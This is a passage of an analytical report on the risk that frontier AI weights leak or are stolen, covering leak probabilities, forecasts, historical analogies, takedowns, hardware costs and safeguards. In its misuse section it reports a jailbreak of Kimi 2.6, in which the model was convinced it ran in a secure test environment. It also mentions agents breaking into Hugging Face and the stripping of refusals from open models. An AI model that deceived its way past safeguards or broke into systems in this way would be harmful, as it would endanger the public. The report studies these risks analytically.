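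AI may also change what attackers in each class can do. Thiergart said someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Tools like this could let a small criminal group attempt what used to take a larger team. Defenders can use them too, as Anthropic did, but the tools protect them only if they find and repair the flaws first. RAND warned in 2024 that its feasibility scores applied to that time and might change substantially.

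Encryption and approval rules are of limited use against a developer's own government if its officials can search the building and compel staff to cooperate. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, but noted that companies would have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

Intelligence services are the hardest attackers to stop, but they have reason to keep stolen weights secret. Hobbyists, resentful employees and careless customers are usually more likely to post a model for anyone to download. SL3 is meant to withstand most of these people, so if everyone who holds the weights meets it, a developer could greatly reduce its risk of a public leak long before it could keep out a leading state. A copy stolen by a state might still become public later, because states also lose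 secrets. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security include several US intelligence agencies.

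## How much do leaks raise the chance that some model goes public?

Small leak hazards add up when several developers hold models of similar strength. A leak hazard is the yearly probability that a developer's weights become public without the developer deciding to release them. If five developers keep a promise not to publish, but each has a leak hazard of 2%, the chance that at least one model goes public is about 10% in one year and about 40% in five. The hazards in these examples are illustrative because nobody has a reliable figure for the real one, but the arithmetic shows which changes would raise or lower the risk most.

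### The basic calculation

Let r be the probability that a developer publishes its weights by choice in a given year, and l its leak hazard for that year. If release and leak are independent, the weights stay private that year with probability (1 − r)(1 − l).

For several developers, multiplying these numbers together gives the probability that every model stays private. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the holdout risk, the chance that at least one model goes public:

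P = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − l₁) × (1 − r₂)(1 − l₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)(1 − lₙ)

A developer that keeps a restraint commitment has an r of zero, but its l stays the same. If five such developers each have a 2% annual chance of a leak, the chance that all five models stay private for a year is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, so the risk of at least one leak is 9.6%. Over five years there are 25 chances for a leak, and the risk rises to 39.7%. To keep the five-year risk down to 5%, each developer would need an annual chance of about 0.2%, or one leak in roughly 500 years.

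The calculation should include only developers whose models have the capability that worries people. One company often develops it first and others catch up. If one developer has the capability in the first year, three in the second and five in the third, and each has a 2% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak over the three years is 16.6%. If all five had the capability from the start, it would be 26.1%.

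### When one developer publishes anyway

If a sixth developer has promised nothing and has a 50% chance of publishing within the year, the chance of a public model is 50% without leaks from the other five and 54.8% with them. This ignores the sixth developer's own risk of a leak. Leaks add only 4.8 points because half the time the sixth developer publishes, so a model would be public anyway.

In general, leaks raise the chance that some model goes public by the probability of a leak multiplied by the probability that nobody publishes a model by choice. Leaks therefore matter most when developers are otherwise very unlikely to publish one.

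| Chance that somebody publishes by choice | Chance of a public model, including leaks | Added by leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 9.6 points |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.6 points |
| 50% | 54.8% | 4.8 points |
| 90% | 91.0% | 1.0 point |

Over five years, the sixth developer accounts for even more of the risk. Its 50% yearly chance of publishing a model compounds to 96.9%, and leaks raise the total only to 98.1%. If the sixth developer joined the agreement and kept to it, with the same 2% leak hazard as the others, the yearly risk would fall to 11.4%, all of it from leaks.

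### Several custodians for one model

The same arithmetic applies within a single developer. If ten custodians each hold a copy of its weights, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking them, the developer's yearly chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Five developers that share their weights this widely have a 22.2% chance of at least one leak in a year, more than double the chance if each developer's yearly risk were 2%.

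Restricted sharing with thousands of people makes a leak much more likely. If each of the 4,000 researchers who reportedly received LLaMA had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the files on, a leak would have been 98% likely. At 1 in 10,000, it would still have been 33% likely.

### Shared suppliers and other links between risks

Developers' risks of a leak are not fully independent, because they rent servers from the same cloud companies, run the same software and hire the same contractors. A single flaw could expose several developers.

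If there is a 1% yearly chance that a failure at one shared supplier exposes all five developers' weights, and other risks bring each developer's total yearly risk to 2%, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 5.9%. This is lower than the 9.6% for independent risks because some of the leaks now happen together. The chance that all five models leak in the same year rises from about three in a billion to just over 1%. The average number of leaked models is still one every ten years, and the chance that the strongest of the five leaks is still 2% a year.

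This comparison holds each developer's total risk fixed. If a shared supplier's failures add to the existing risks, a leak becomes more likely. Adding the same 1% shared chance while leaving each developer's own 2% unchanged raises the chance of at least one leak to 10.5%.

Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect to sharing a supplier, since all the developers may be safer or less safe than people think. If l is equally likely to be 0.4% or 3.6%, the average is still 2%, but the five-year risk for five developers is 34.8%, compared with 39.7% if l is known to be 2%. Most of the expected leaks occur in the 3.6% case, where a second or third leak adds nothing to the chance of at least one.

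Withholding a model could also raise the developer's own leak hazard. When every developer withholds its best model, a stolen copy becomes more valuable because nobody can download a comparable one, and employees who think the public should have the model gain a reason to post it themselves. If universal restraint doubled each developer's yearly hazard from 2% to 4%, the yearly chance of at least one leak among five developers would be 18.5%. Restraint would still remove the much larger risk of deliberate publication, but it would reduce the total risk by less than the basic calculation implies.

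### Theft that turns into a leak

Some leaks go straight to the public, as when a customer's employee posts the files. Others start with a thief who keeps the weights for a while. Let d be the yearly probability of a direct leak, t the yearly probability of theft, and q the probability that a thief's copy later becomes public. When these probabilities are small, the yearly leak hazard l is about d + t × q. If d is 0.5%, t is 5% and q is 10%, l is about 1%, half from each route.

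The split matters because t could be large while l stays small. A 20% yearly chance of theft by an intelligence service that publishes one stolen model in a hundred adds only 0.2 percentage points to l. A state that published a stolen model would also risk being found out, since, as *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* points out, a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state released it or sold access to it, for instance by testing for a hidden trigger. The post also raises the possibility, which Banerjee thinks very unlikely, that AI tools could make attack so much easier than defence that many less capable groups could steal weights. This would raise t and probably q too, since such groups have less to lose by posting what they take.

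Past thefts complicate the yearly figure. A thief could take weights in 2026 and post them in 2028, so a developer that improves its defences still faces some risk that weights stolen earlier will leak.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, gives one way to estimate t. He counts a developer as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal its weights within two months. If five such developers each face one attempt a year, the annual chance of at least one theft is 22.6%. If one stolen model in ten then becomes public, the annual chance of a leak by this route is 2.5%.

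### What forecasters say about weight theft

Published forecasts give only weak support for any value of l. Most are about theft, many have few participants, and none gives a reliable estimate of how often stolen weights become public.

Dean's analysis is the most detailed. He models China stealing the best model of the leading US company in early 2027. He also polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops and reports a "strong consensus" that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. Attendees may worry about theft more than other experts do.

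Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading US company could work with the weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. He estimates that roughly 0.5% of staff with sensitive access, or about five in a thousand, were then passing secrets to another state, as spies or under pressure, and that this share rises to 1% in 2026. He considers the initial rate roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the most important employees of the Manhattan Project. Because the estimate covers people working for a state, it is more informative about t than about q.

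In May 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...* gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack had taken proprietary weights. If the risk is spread evenly over the four companies and the seven months then remaining, each has about a 20% chance per year of disclosing such a theft. Two accounts that appear to be bots argued for 18% and about 25%, which imply yearly chances of about 8% and 12% per company. One of them pointed out that a thief would have to get the weights themselves and the company would then have to announce it. The market had 36 traders, and no such announcement was known by the end of November.

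Other markets are even thinner. Three traders had bet on Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier AI developer...* when it stood at 50%, which is what someone with no information might guess. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question closer to l, on whether any frontier laboratory's weights will be stolen or leaked before 2030. Only six people had answered it in late 2024, when it appeared in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*.

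In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. By September, 14 people had forecast on the Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July 2026...*. Their combined forecast was a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had taken OpenAI weights.

One of these questions has resolved. In 2022 Meta gave selected researchers access to a language model called OPT-175B. The 57 participants in Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) put the chance of a leak or hack before 2023 at 1%, and neither happened. Two months after that deadline, the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared in much the same way, were posted on 4chan. The low forecast may have been reasonable, particularly if people updated it when little time remained, but one correct forecast is weak evidence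 about the next model.

The historical record is also too short to narrow the estimate much. Suppose five developers have each kept a closed frontier model for three years without a public leak. If each developer had a 2% chance of a leak per year, the chance of no leaks over those 15 developer-years would be 74%. At 18% per year, it would still be 5%, so this record would rule out only very high rates. Rates of 0.2% and 10% per year are both consistent with it, but over five years they would give a 5% and a 93% chance, respectively, of a leak from at least one of the five developers.

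### Weakest links

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped provide them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described goods whose total supply is not simply the sum of people's contributions. Under his weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to the article gives this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution. For example, if neighbours build a sea wall in sections, the water comes in at the lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the level for everyone.

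Keeping a capability private is a weakest-link problem, because it fails as soon as one model with that capability becomes public. For people who want the capability, access is a best-shot good, since they need only one strong public model.

The rule describes the outcome exactly, but it is only a rough guide to where security effort reduces risk most. Suppose four developers each have a yearly leak hazard of 0.5% and a fifth has 5%. The yearly risk that at least one leaks is 6.9%. Bringing the fifth up to the others' standard cuts this to 2.5%, while making the other four perfectly secure cuts it only to 5%. Improving the fifth helps most because it has the most risk to remove, but improving the others still helps. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls goods with this pattern "weaker-link" and treats Hirshleifer's rule as the extreme case.

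The weakest-link rule is also supposed to make people less likely to free-ride, or leave the work to others, because a neighbour's high wall can't make up for my low one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where people contributed in turn. As they had predicted, there was least free riding under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

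This is only modestly encouraging for AI developers, because they can't easily see how much the others are doing. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* analysed the case in which each participant knows only its own costs. It found several possible equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour, and even the best was inefficient. If every developer expects the others to be careless, extra spending on security looks wasteful, so everyone's security can stay low.

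A developer has a private reason to protect its weights, since a leak gives away a product it paid to build. That should justify some spending on security even when it expects others to fail. But this spending benefits the public less when someone else is likely to publish a model. If there is a 90% chance that someone else deliberately releases one, eliminating every leak among five restrained developers lowers the chance that some model goes public by only one percentage point.

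### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same arithmetic to explain why well-meaning people may do something harmful. Suppose several people can each publish a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether publishing would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, one overly optimistic person is enough for it to be published, so the group publishes too often even if its members' estimates are unbiased on average.

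In their model, each person's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error. If p is the probability that one person mistakenly judges a harmful act to be good, the probability that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one person wrongly acts is then about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

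This theory concerns r, the chance of deliberate publication, which changes differently from l, the chance of a leak, as a model becomes more dangerous. Suppose that over a year, five developers each decide once whether to publish, and each also has a 2% chance of a leak.

| True value of publishing | Somebody publishes by mistake | At least one leak | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmful) | 57.8% | 9.6% | 61.9% |
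| −2 (very harmful) | 10.9% | 9.6% | 19.4% |
| −3 (extremely harmful) | 0.7% | 9.6% | 10.2% |

When publishing a model would be obviously disastrous, hardly anyone will think it is a good idea, but the model could still become public through an accident or theft, so almost all of the risk comes from leaks. The leak column may understate this risk, because thieves may try harder to get the most dangerous models.

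Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They can share their evidence, demand a higher estimate before acting, or leave the decision to a group or institution. With four people, and given the model's assumptions about their prior knowledge, the best threshold is an estimate of about 1 rather than zero. A majority vote also helps. If the true value is −1, five developers that vote and accept the result publish by mistake only 3.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% without a vote. But voting doesn't reduce their risk of leaks, and when leaks are included, the chance that a model becomes public is 12.4%.

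The discussion under the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is about people who draw conclusions from others' restraint. For example, a developer that notices five competitors keeping similar models private might reconsider its own plan to publish. This too can affect only decisions to publish, so it can't prevent theft or stop someone from making a folder public by accident.

An insider who leaks weights out of conviction is a partial exception. Bostrom and colleagues apply their model to journalists with sensitive documents, since the more of them have a document, the more likely one is to publish it. For weights, the relevant number is then the number of people who could get a copy out, not the number of developers. If all 1,000 employees in Dean's estimate could publish the weights, and each had one chance in 50,000 per year of deciding to, the company would face about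 a 2% chance of a leak each year from this source alone. Some of these people might accept the principle of conformity and respect the group's decision.

Asking potential leakers to imagine a vote among everyone with access would not persuade all of them to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret US documents about the war in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed publication, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against the leak, which many people would consider the wrong result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have supported him. An employee who believes the public has a right to a powerful model could reason the same way and post the weights without guilt.

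### How much earlier the public gets the model

A leak has a larger effect the longer the public would otherwise have waited for an equally capable model, so the lag between closed and open models is a rough measure of the effect of leaking the leading model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its researchers compared models using the organisation's own index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and measured the lag as the time since the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better.

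The test is generous to open models, because it counts them as having caught up if they beat the older leader in at least 5% of the statistical resamples. If they must instead have a higher central estimate than the older leader, the lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about as large as the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

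The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's index also leaves out models that companies haven't released. A thief who published one of these would bring public access forward by the normal lag plus the time the company would have kept it private.

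The lag also depends on the capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, put leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In the institute's tests, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, roughly matched the most cyber-capable closed models of four months earlier on short tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, put the October gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

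A leak would shorten this gap, which AISI treats as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use similar models without safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar argument about the wider danger from AI. That argument depends on closed models being about six months ahead, which leaves time to warn people and prepare.

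Weights lose value as newer models come out, but how fast is uncertain. Asked in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* whether the next generation would limit the value of stolen weights, Nevo, who led the RAND study of weight security, said it depends. A company that wants to compete with the latest products needs a recent model, but a criminal who only needs to break into poorly defended computers can keep using an old one. For that purpose, the leak matters until an open model can do the same.

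If all developers stopped publishing open models, the best open model would stay the same, and the time since it last matched the leading closed model would grow by a day each day. A four-month lag would become 16 months after a year. If closed models kept improving by about 12 index points a year, the pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the gap would widen over that year from 8 points to about 20.

| Time since the last open release | Lag that a leak of the leading model would remove | Lag multiplied by a 9.6% yearly chance of a leak |
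|---|---|---|
| None (releases continue) | 4 months | 0.4 months |
| 1 year | 16 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 years | 28 months | 2.7 months |
| 5 years | 64 months | 6.1 months |

The last column gives a rough expected effect, assuming that any leak would be of a leading model and that none has happened since the last release. The same 2% hazard per developer has about seven times as large an expected effect on public access after two years without open releases as it does now. If leaks were the only way models became public, five developers with that hazard would together have a leak about every ten years on average, and each leak would make years of progress public at once.

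A partial halt to open releases would have a smaller effect. If one developer kept publishing models a year behind the leading ones, the lag in public access would settle at about 12 months. A leak of the leading model would then bring access forward by a year, while a leak from a developer ten months behind would bring it forward by only two months.

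## What happens once a copy is outside the developer's control?

What happens to a stolen model depends first on who has it, because most thieves have a reason to keep it to themselves. If the weights reach a public site, the developer has little chance of getting them back. From then on, the main limit on who can use a very large model is the cost of the machines that run it.

### Who has the copy, and what they want

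A state that steals a model usually wants an advantage over other states, and publishing the weights would give the model to all of them. But the theft may give hundreds more people the ability to publish the weights, including the hackers, the engineers who run the model and staff at any companies the state asks for help. If 200 people had access, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of posting the files, the chance of a leak would be about 2% a year and 10% over five years.

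Criminals who want money can sell the weights. A buyer will pay more for something that few others have, so the seller has a reason not to publish them. But every sale adds a holder, and the seller can't control what buyers do. With ten buyers, each with a 5% chance of eventually posting the model, the chance that it becomes public is about 40%.

Criminals can also demand a ransom and threaten to publish the weights if the developer refuses. A leak is more likely after a ransom demand than after a quiet sale, because the threat works only if thieves sometimes carry it out. Paying doesn't rule out a leak, since the thief can keep a copy.

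A rival company that obtained the weights would probably limit them to a small team, because the developer could sue if it found out. The team could study how the model works, or train the company's own model on the stolen model's answers. If the company then published its own model, the public would get some of the stolen model's ability without access to its weights. A less careful rival might lightly retrain the stolen weights and release them under a new name, hoping that the retraining had removed any watermark.

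Enthusiasts and activists are the most likely to post the files publicly, as happened with LLaMA and miqu. Anyone who downloads them can then post them again.

The earlier calculation used a single probability, q, that a thief's copy later becomes public. In practice, q varies widely between thieves and can change when a copy passes from one thief to another.

### Hacking tools that reached the public

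In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the Equation Group, a team that many experts believe belongs to the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, the Shadow Brokers first released samples and offered the full collection to the highest bidder. They published more over the following months, ending with a large batch in April 2017.

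That batch included EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May, attackers used it to infect more than 300,000 computers with WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that WannaCry and NotPetya, another attack that used the leaked tools, each caused billions of dollars in damage.

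The Shadow Brokers put stolen hacking tools up for auction and later published them. Nobody has established who they were, so their motive is uncertain, and the auction may have been a pretence. A thief who failed to find a buyer for a model might also publish it, particularly as newer models reduced its price.

Another group had been using some of these tools before the leak. Buckeye, an espionage group that Axios links to China, used a variant of one of them in Hong Kong in March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published it, but Symantec did not report this until 2019. Someone can therefore secretly hold and use material before it leaks publicly, and the leak may not reveal them.

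However, Buckeye may not have stolen the tools. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack. It found less support for the idea that Buckeye got into a poorly secured server or received the tools from an insider. If Buckeye did rebuild them, the closest equivalent in AI is distillation rather than weight theft.

Leaked weights also differ from the leaked NSA tools in what happens after publication. Microsoft had fixed several of the Windows flaws in March 2017, a month before the final batch of tools came out, and WannaCry spread through computers that lacked the fix. No single update can protect people against a capable model, because the model can help with many tasks, including searching for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. On the other hand, the NSA's tools were small programs that ran on ordinary computers, so attackers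 worldwide could use them within weeks. A frontier model would spread more slowly, because few people have the hardware to run it.

### Atomic secrets that one state kept

In the 1940s, spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, estimates that they probably sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet device, tested in August 1949, had virtually the same design as the one the United States had tested in New Mexico in 1945. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb eventually, but that spying let it avoid the Americans' dead ends and work much faster and more cheaply.

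The Soviet government had no reason to publish the stolen designs and kept them to itself. The case shows that a state can steal a valuable secret and use it for years without a public leak.

According to OSTI, most of the spies in the Manhattan Project volunteered, and most acted from ideology rather than for money. Three of them worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about each other. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never discovered who it was. An insider at an AI developer with similar convictions about AI would not need a foreign government, because they could upload the weights anonymously.

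A bomb design is also much less useful on its own than a set of weights. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and a plant to make plutonium, and it produced its first plutonium metal only in mid-1949, shortly before the test. Even if it had published the design, hardly anyone could have built the bomb. Somebody with a model's weights needs only chips to run the model, and companies rent those out by the hour. Many more people would therefore want a leaked model, and more of those who held a secret copy might be tempted to share it.

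### Getting copies taken down

A developer's usual remedy is a copyright notice like the one Meta sent to GitHub over LLaMA. Under US law, a site that promptly removes the material named in a notice is protected from liability for what its users uploaded, so sites tend to comply without deciding whether the claim is right. The uploader can object, and the site may then restore the files unless the sender goes to court. But the objection must include a name and address, which an anonymous leaker will not want to give. A notice can therefore succeed even when the legal claim is weak.

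A copyright claim over weights may well be weak, because copyright protects what people create, and a training program sets the weights automatically. One entry in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a legal guide, says that no single right covers a whole AI system, and that copyright covers the code and trade secret law covers the weights. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that neither copyright nor trade secret law has kept up, which leaves contracts as the last real protection.

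Trade secret law and contracts both help less after a leak. The developer can sue a thief for taking a trade secret, but a court may decide that files on thousands of computers are no longer secret. A contract with a customer doesn't bind a stranger who downloads the files from 4chan.

European law also protects some databases that took substantial investment to assemble, but it is unclear whether weights qualify, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases* (2024). In Britain, the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty that the weights of Stability AI's image model were illegal copies of protected works, according to IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies*. That case was about the rights of people whose work a developer uses for training, and it does not establish whether the developer has any copyright in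 the weights.

Sites can remove models under their own rules, without a copyright claim. Bengio and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face and GitHub could use their terms of service to remove models that people have modified for harmful purposes. This works only on sites that choose to cooperate.

Torrents are harder to suppress. To join one, a person needs only a short string of characters, computed from the files, which anyone can put in an email or a forum post. A developer can get websites to delete that string, but can't make everyone who saved it do the same. A torrent stops working when nobody with a complete copy is still sharing it, but this is unlikely to happen soon to a popular model, even a large one. A two-terabyte model fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in about two days.

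### Microsoft's attempt to recall WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of models whose largest version had 141 billion parameters and was based on Mistral's open Mixtral 8x22B. Within hours, Microsoft tried to recall the models by deleting them from GitHub and Hugging Face. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or hateful output, because it was unfamiliar with a new release process.

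Several people had downloaded Microsoft's WizardLM-2 models and uploaded them again before the company withdrew them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, which concluded that nobody could remove them from the internet. The withdrawal also attracted attention. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a post by the model-hosting company OctoAI, describes Reddit users clamouring for a model they assumed was toxic.

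OctoAI kept offering the model, and its partner Vijil ran the kind of test that Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 had an average pass rate of 98.3% across nine categories, compared with 89.5% for the Mixtral model it was built on. OctoAI wanted customers to use the model, so it was not a neutral judge. But if the results are right, there was little harm for the recall to prevent. The people who copied WizardLM-2 in its first hours did not know this and would have spread a worse model just as quickly.

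Copies of the model were still available more than two years after Microsoft deleted the original. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page for one copy showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still listed access to the model at 62 cents per million tokens.

Microsoft's attempt to recall WizardLM-2 was weak. The company had released the model under a permissive open-source licence, which gave people grounds to keep sharing it, and the Hugging Face copy stayed up for so long that Microsoft does not seem to have pressed for its removal. The owner of a leaked model would have a better legal case and more reason to pursue it. The owner could probably get copies removed from the best-known sites, as Meta tried to do with LLaMA, but the torrents would remain.

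### Running a trillion parameters

Leading developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so a trillion parameters is only a convenient figure, and some models may be several times larger. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. Official figures for smaller models fit this rule. Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x22B* (2024) page lists about 283 GB of memory for the model's 141 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight, and 71 GB at four.

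The table shows how many machines would be needed just to hold the weights. Running the model takes more memory, because it also has to store the text it is working on.

| Bits per weight | Size of a trillion weights | Data-centre chips (141 GB each) | Small AI desktops (128 GB each) | High-end consumer graphics cards (24 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 15 | 16 | 84 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 8 | 42 |
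| 4 | 500 GB | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| About 2 | 240 GB | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The last row is based on a real model, Qwen3.5, which is open and has 397 billion parameters. Willison notes that it takes up 807 GB on Hugging Face and that the company Unsloth has published compressed versions as small as 94.2 GB. That is about 1.9 bits per weight. A copy compressed this heavily would probably lose quality, like the smallest versions of miqu.

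In 2026 Willison tested a model with 27 billion parameters on his MacBook Pro and on an Nvidia DGX Spark, one of the 128 GB desktops in the table. A trillion-parameter model is 37 times as large. An enthusiast could link several of these desktops to hold it, but it would not fit in one laptop's memory.

A patient person might be able to run a leaked model of about a trillion weights on one computer by reading the weights from a fast drive. Many large models activate only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion of its 397 billion, or about 4%. If the leaked model did the same, each token would need about 43 billion weights, which take up 21 GB at four bits each. A drive that reads 7 GB per second would load them in about three seconds. At that speed, a 500-word answer would take more than half an hour, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand would add over eight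 hours. A model run this way would be nearly useless for long tasks such as breaking into a network.

Renting is much more practical. A server with eight of the data-centre chips in the table has enough memory to hold a four-bit copy, with plenty left over for running it. Assuming a plausible price of $3 an hour per chip, the server would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a criminal gang or a small company could. One server can also handle requests from many people at once, so if 100 people shared it, each would pay about $175 a month.

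If a commercial host offers the leaked model, its customers need only an internet connection to use it. The WizardLM-2 listing shows that hosts will keep selling a model after its developer has withdrawn it, and Featherless offers a version of miqu, which Mistral never licensed. Large cloud companies would probably refuse to sell a leaked model if its owner objected, because many of them also do business with that owner. A host in a country where the developer could not easily sue might sell it anyway.

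A host could also restore some of the control lost in the leak, but whether it would do so depends on why its customers chose it over the developer.

### What the leaked files leave out

Running a model requires its weights, its tokeniser (a file that specifies how to turn text into the numbers the model reads) and software that carries out the model's calculations in the right order. A thief who copied a whole model folder would probably get all three. Someone who had only the weights would have to work out the other two, which is difficult but much cheaper than training a model.

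Developers also know things about their models that the files may not contain, such as the good settings that LLaMA's early users lacked. A modern product relies on much more, including the instructions that the developer gives the model at the start of each conversation and the programs that let it search the web, run code and work on a task for hours. Without these, a leaked model may perform noticeably worse than the official one at first. Enthusiasts could build substitutes, sometimes with the help of other leaks. Claude Code's leaked source, for example, shows how Anthropic built one such program.

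The leaker does not get the developer's later versions. The model's knowledge stops when its training data ends, and nobody fixes its faults centrally. This would matter more to a business than to a criminal. A scammer does not need a model that knows last month's news, and would benefit because the developer could not add better safeguards to the copy.

### Safeguards after a leak

Anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals, but some protection can last longer if the developer builds it in early. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although it may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI used some techniques of this kind for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, and reported that versions it deliberately retrained for harm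 did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to accept a weaker model in exchange for this protection.

A leak could also make the developer's other models less safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An attacker with a leaked copy could privately try thousands of ways around its safeguards without risking an account, then use the best ones on the version the developer still runs. The developer would have to assume its current models shared the leaked model's weaknesses until it had checked.

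### Evidence of misuse

There is little public evidence about how people misuse open-weight models, and much of it consists of demonstrations. CBS News describes one from 2026 in which Mindgard, which sells protection for AI systems, bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A researcher tampered with the model's standing instructions and convinced it that it was running in a secure test environment. Mindgard says that Kimi then produced information about cyberattacks, chemical weapons and terrorism. It also wrote instructions for a second assistant with fewer restrictions. The work took a week, and Moonshot did not reply when Mindgard told it about the results.

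The demonstration shows that the refusals were easy to defeat, as one would expect when the user controls the model's instructions. It does not show that the answers were accurate or would have helped somebody who already had a search engine. Mindgard also benefits if companies worry about such attacks. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it". Hugging Face lists thousands of such models, which is consistent with his claim, but the number of listings does not measure how many people use them for harm.

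Much of the evidence of real misuse comes from closed models. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies that found criminals and state-linked groups using the companies' tools in cyberattacks. No one has comparable records for models that people run privately, so the difference in reported cases is weak evidence of which kind people misuse more.

Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, partly because they argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that he thought it at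 least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop.

The companies' argument applies less well to leaks. A hospital or bank can use a model that its developer has published, but its lawyers would probably forbid it to run stolen weights. Criminals could still run them, so a leak would help attackers more than defenders unless the developer responded by offering defenders the official version.

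## What must a commitment not to release weights say about security?

A developer that promises only not to publish its weights does not break that promise if the weights leak and strangers download them. To cover leaks as well, the promise would have to specify how well the developer must guard the weights, what records it must keep for outsiders to check, and how soon it must report a theft. As of early December 2026, no rule in force sets these requirements with a measurable standard of security.

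### Is a careless developer a holdout?

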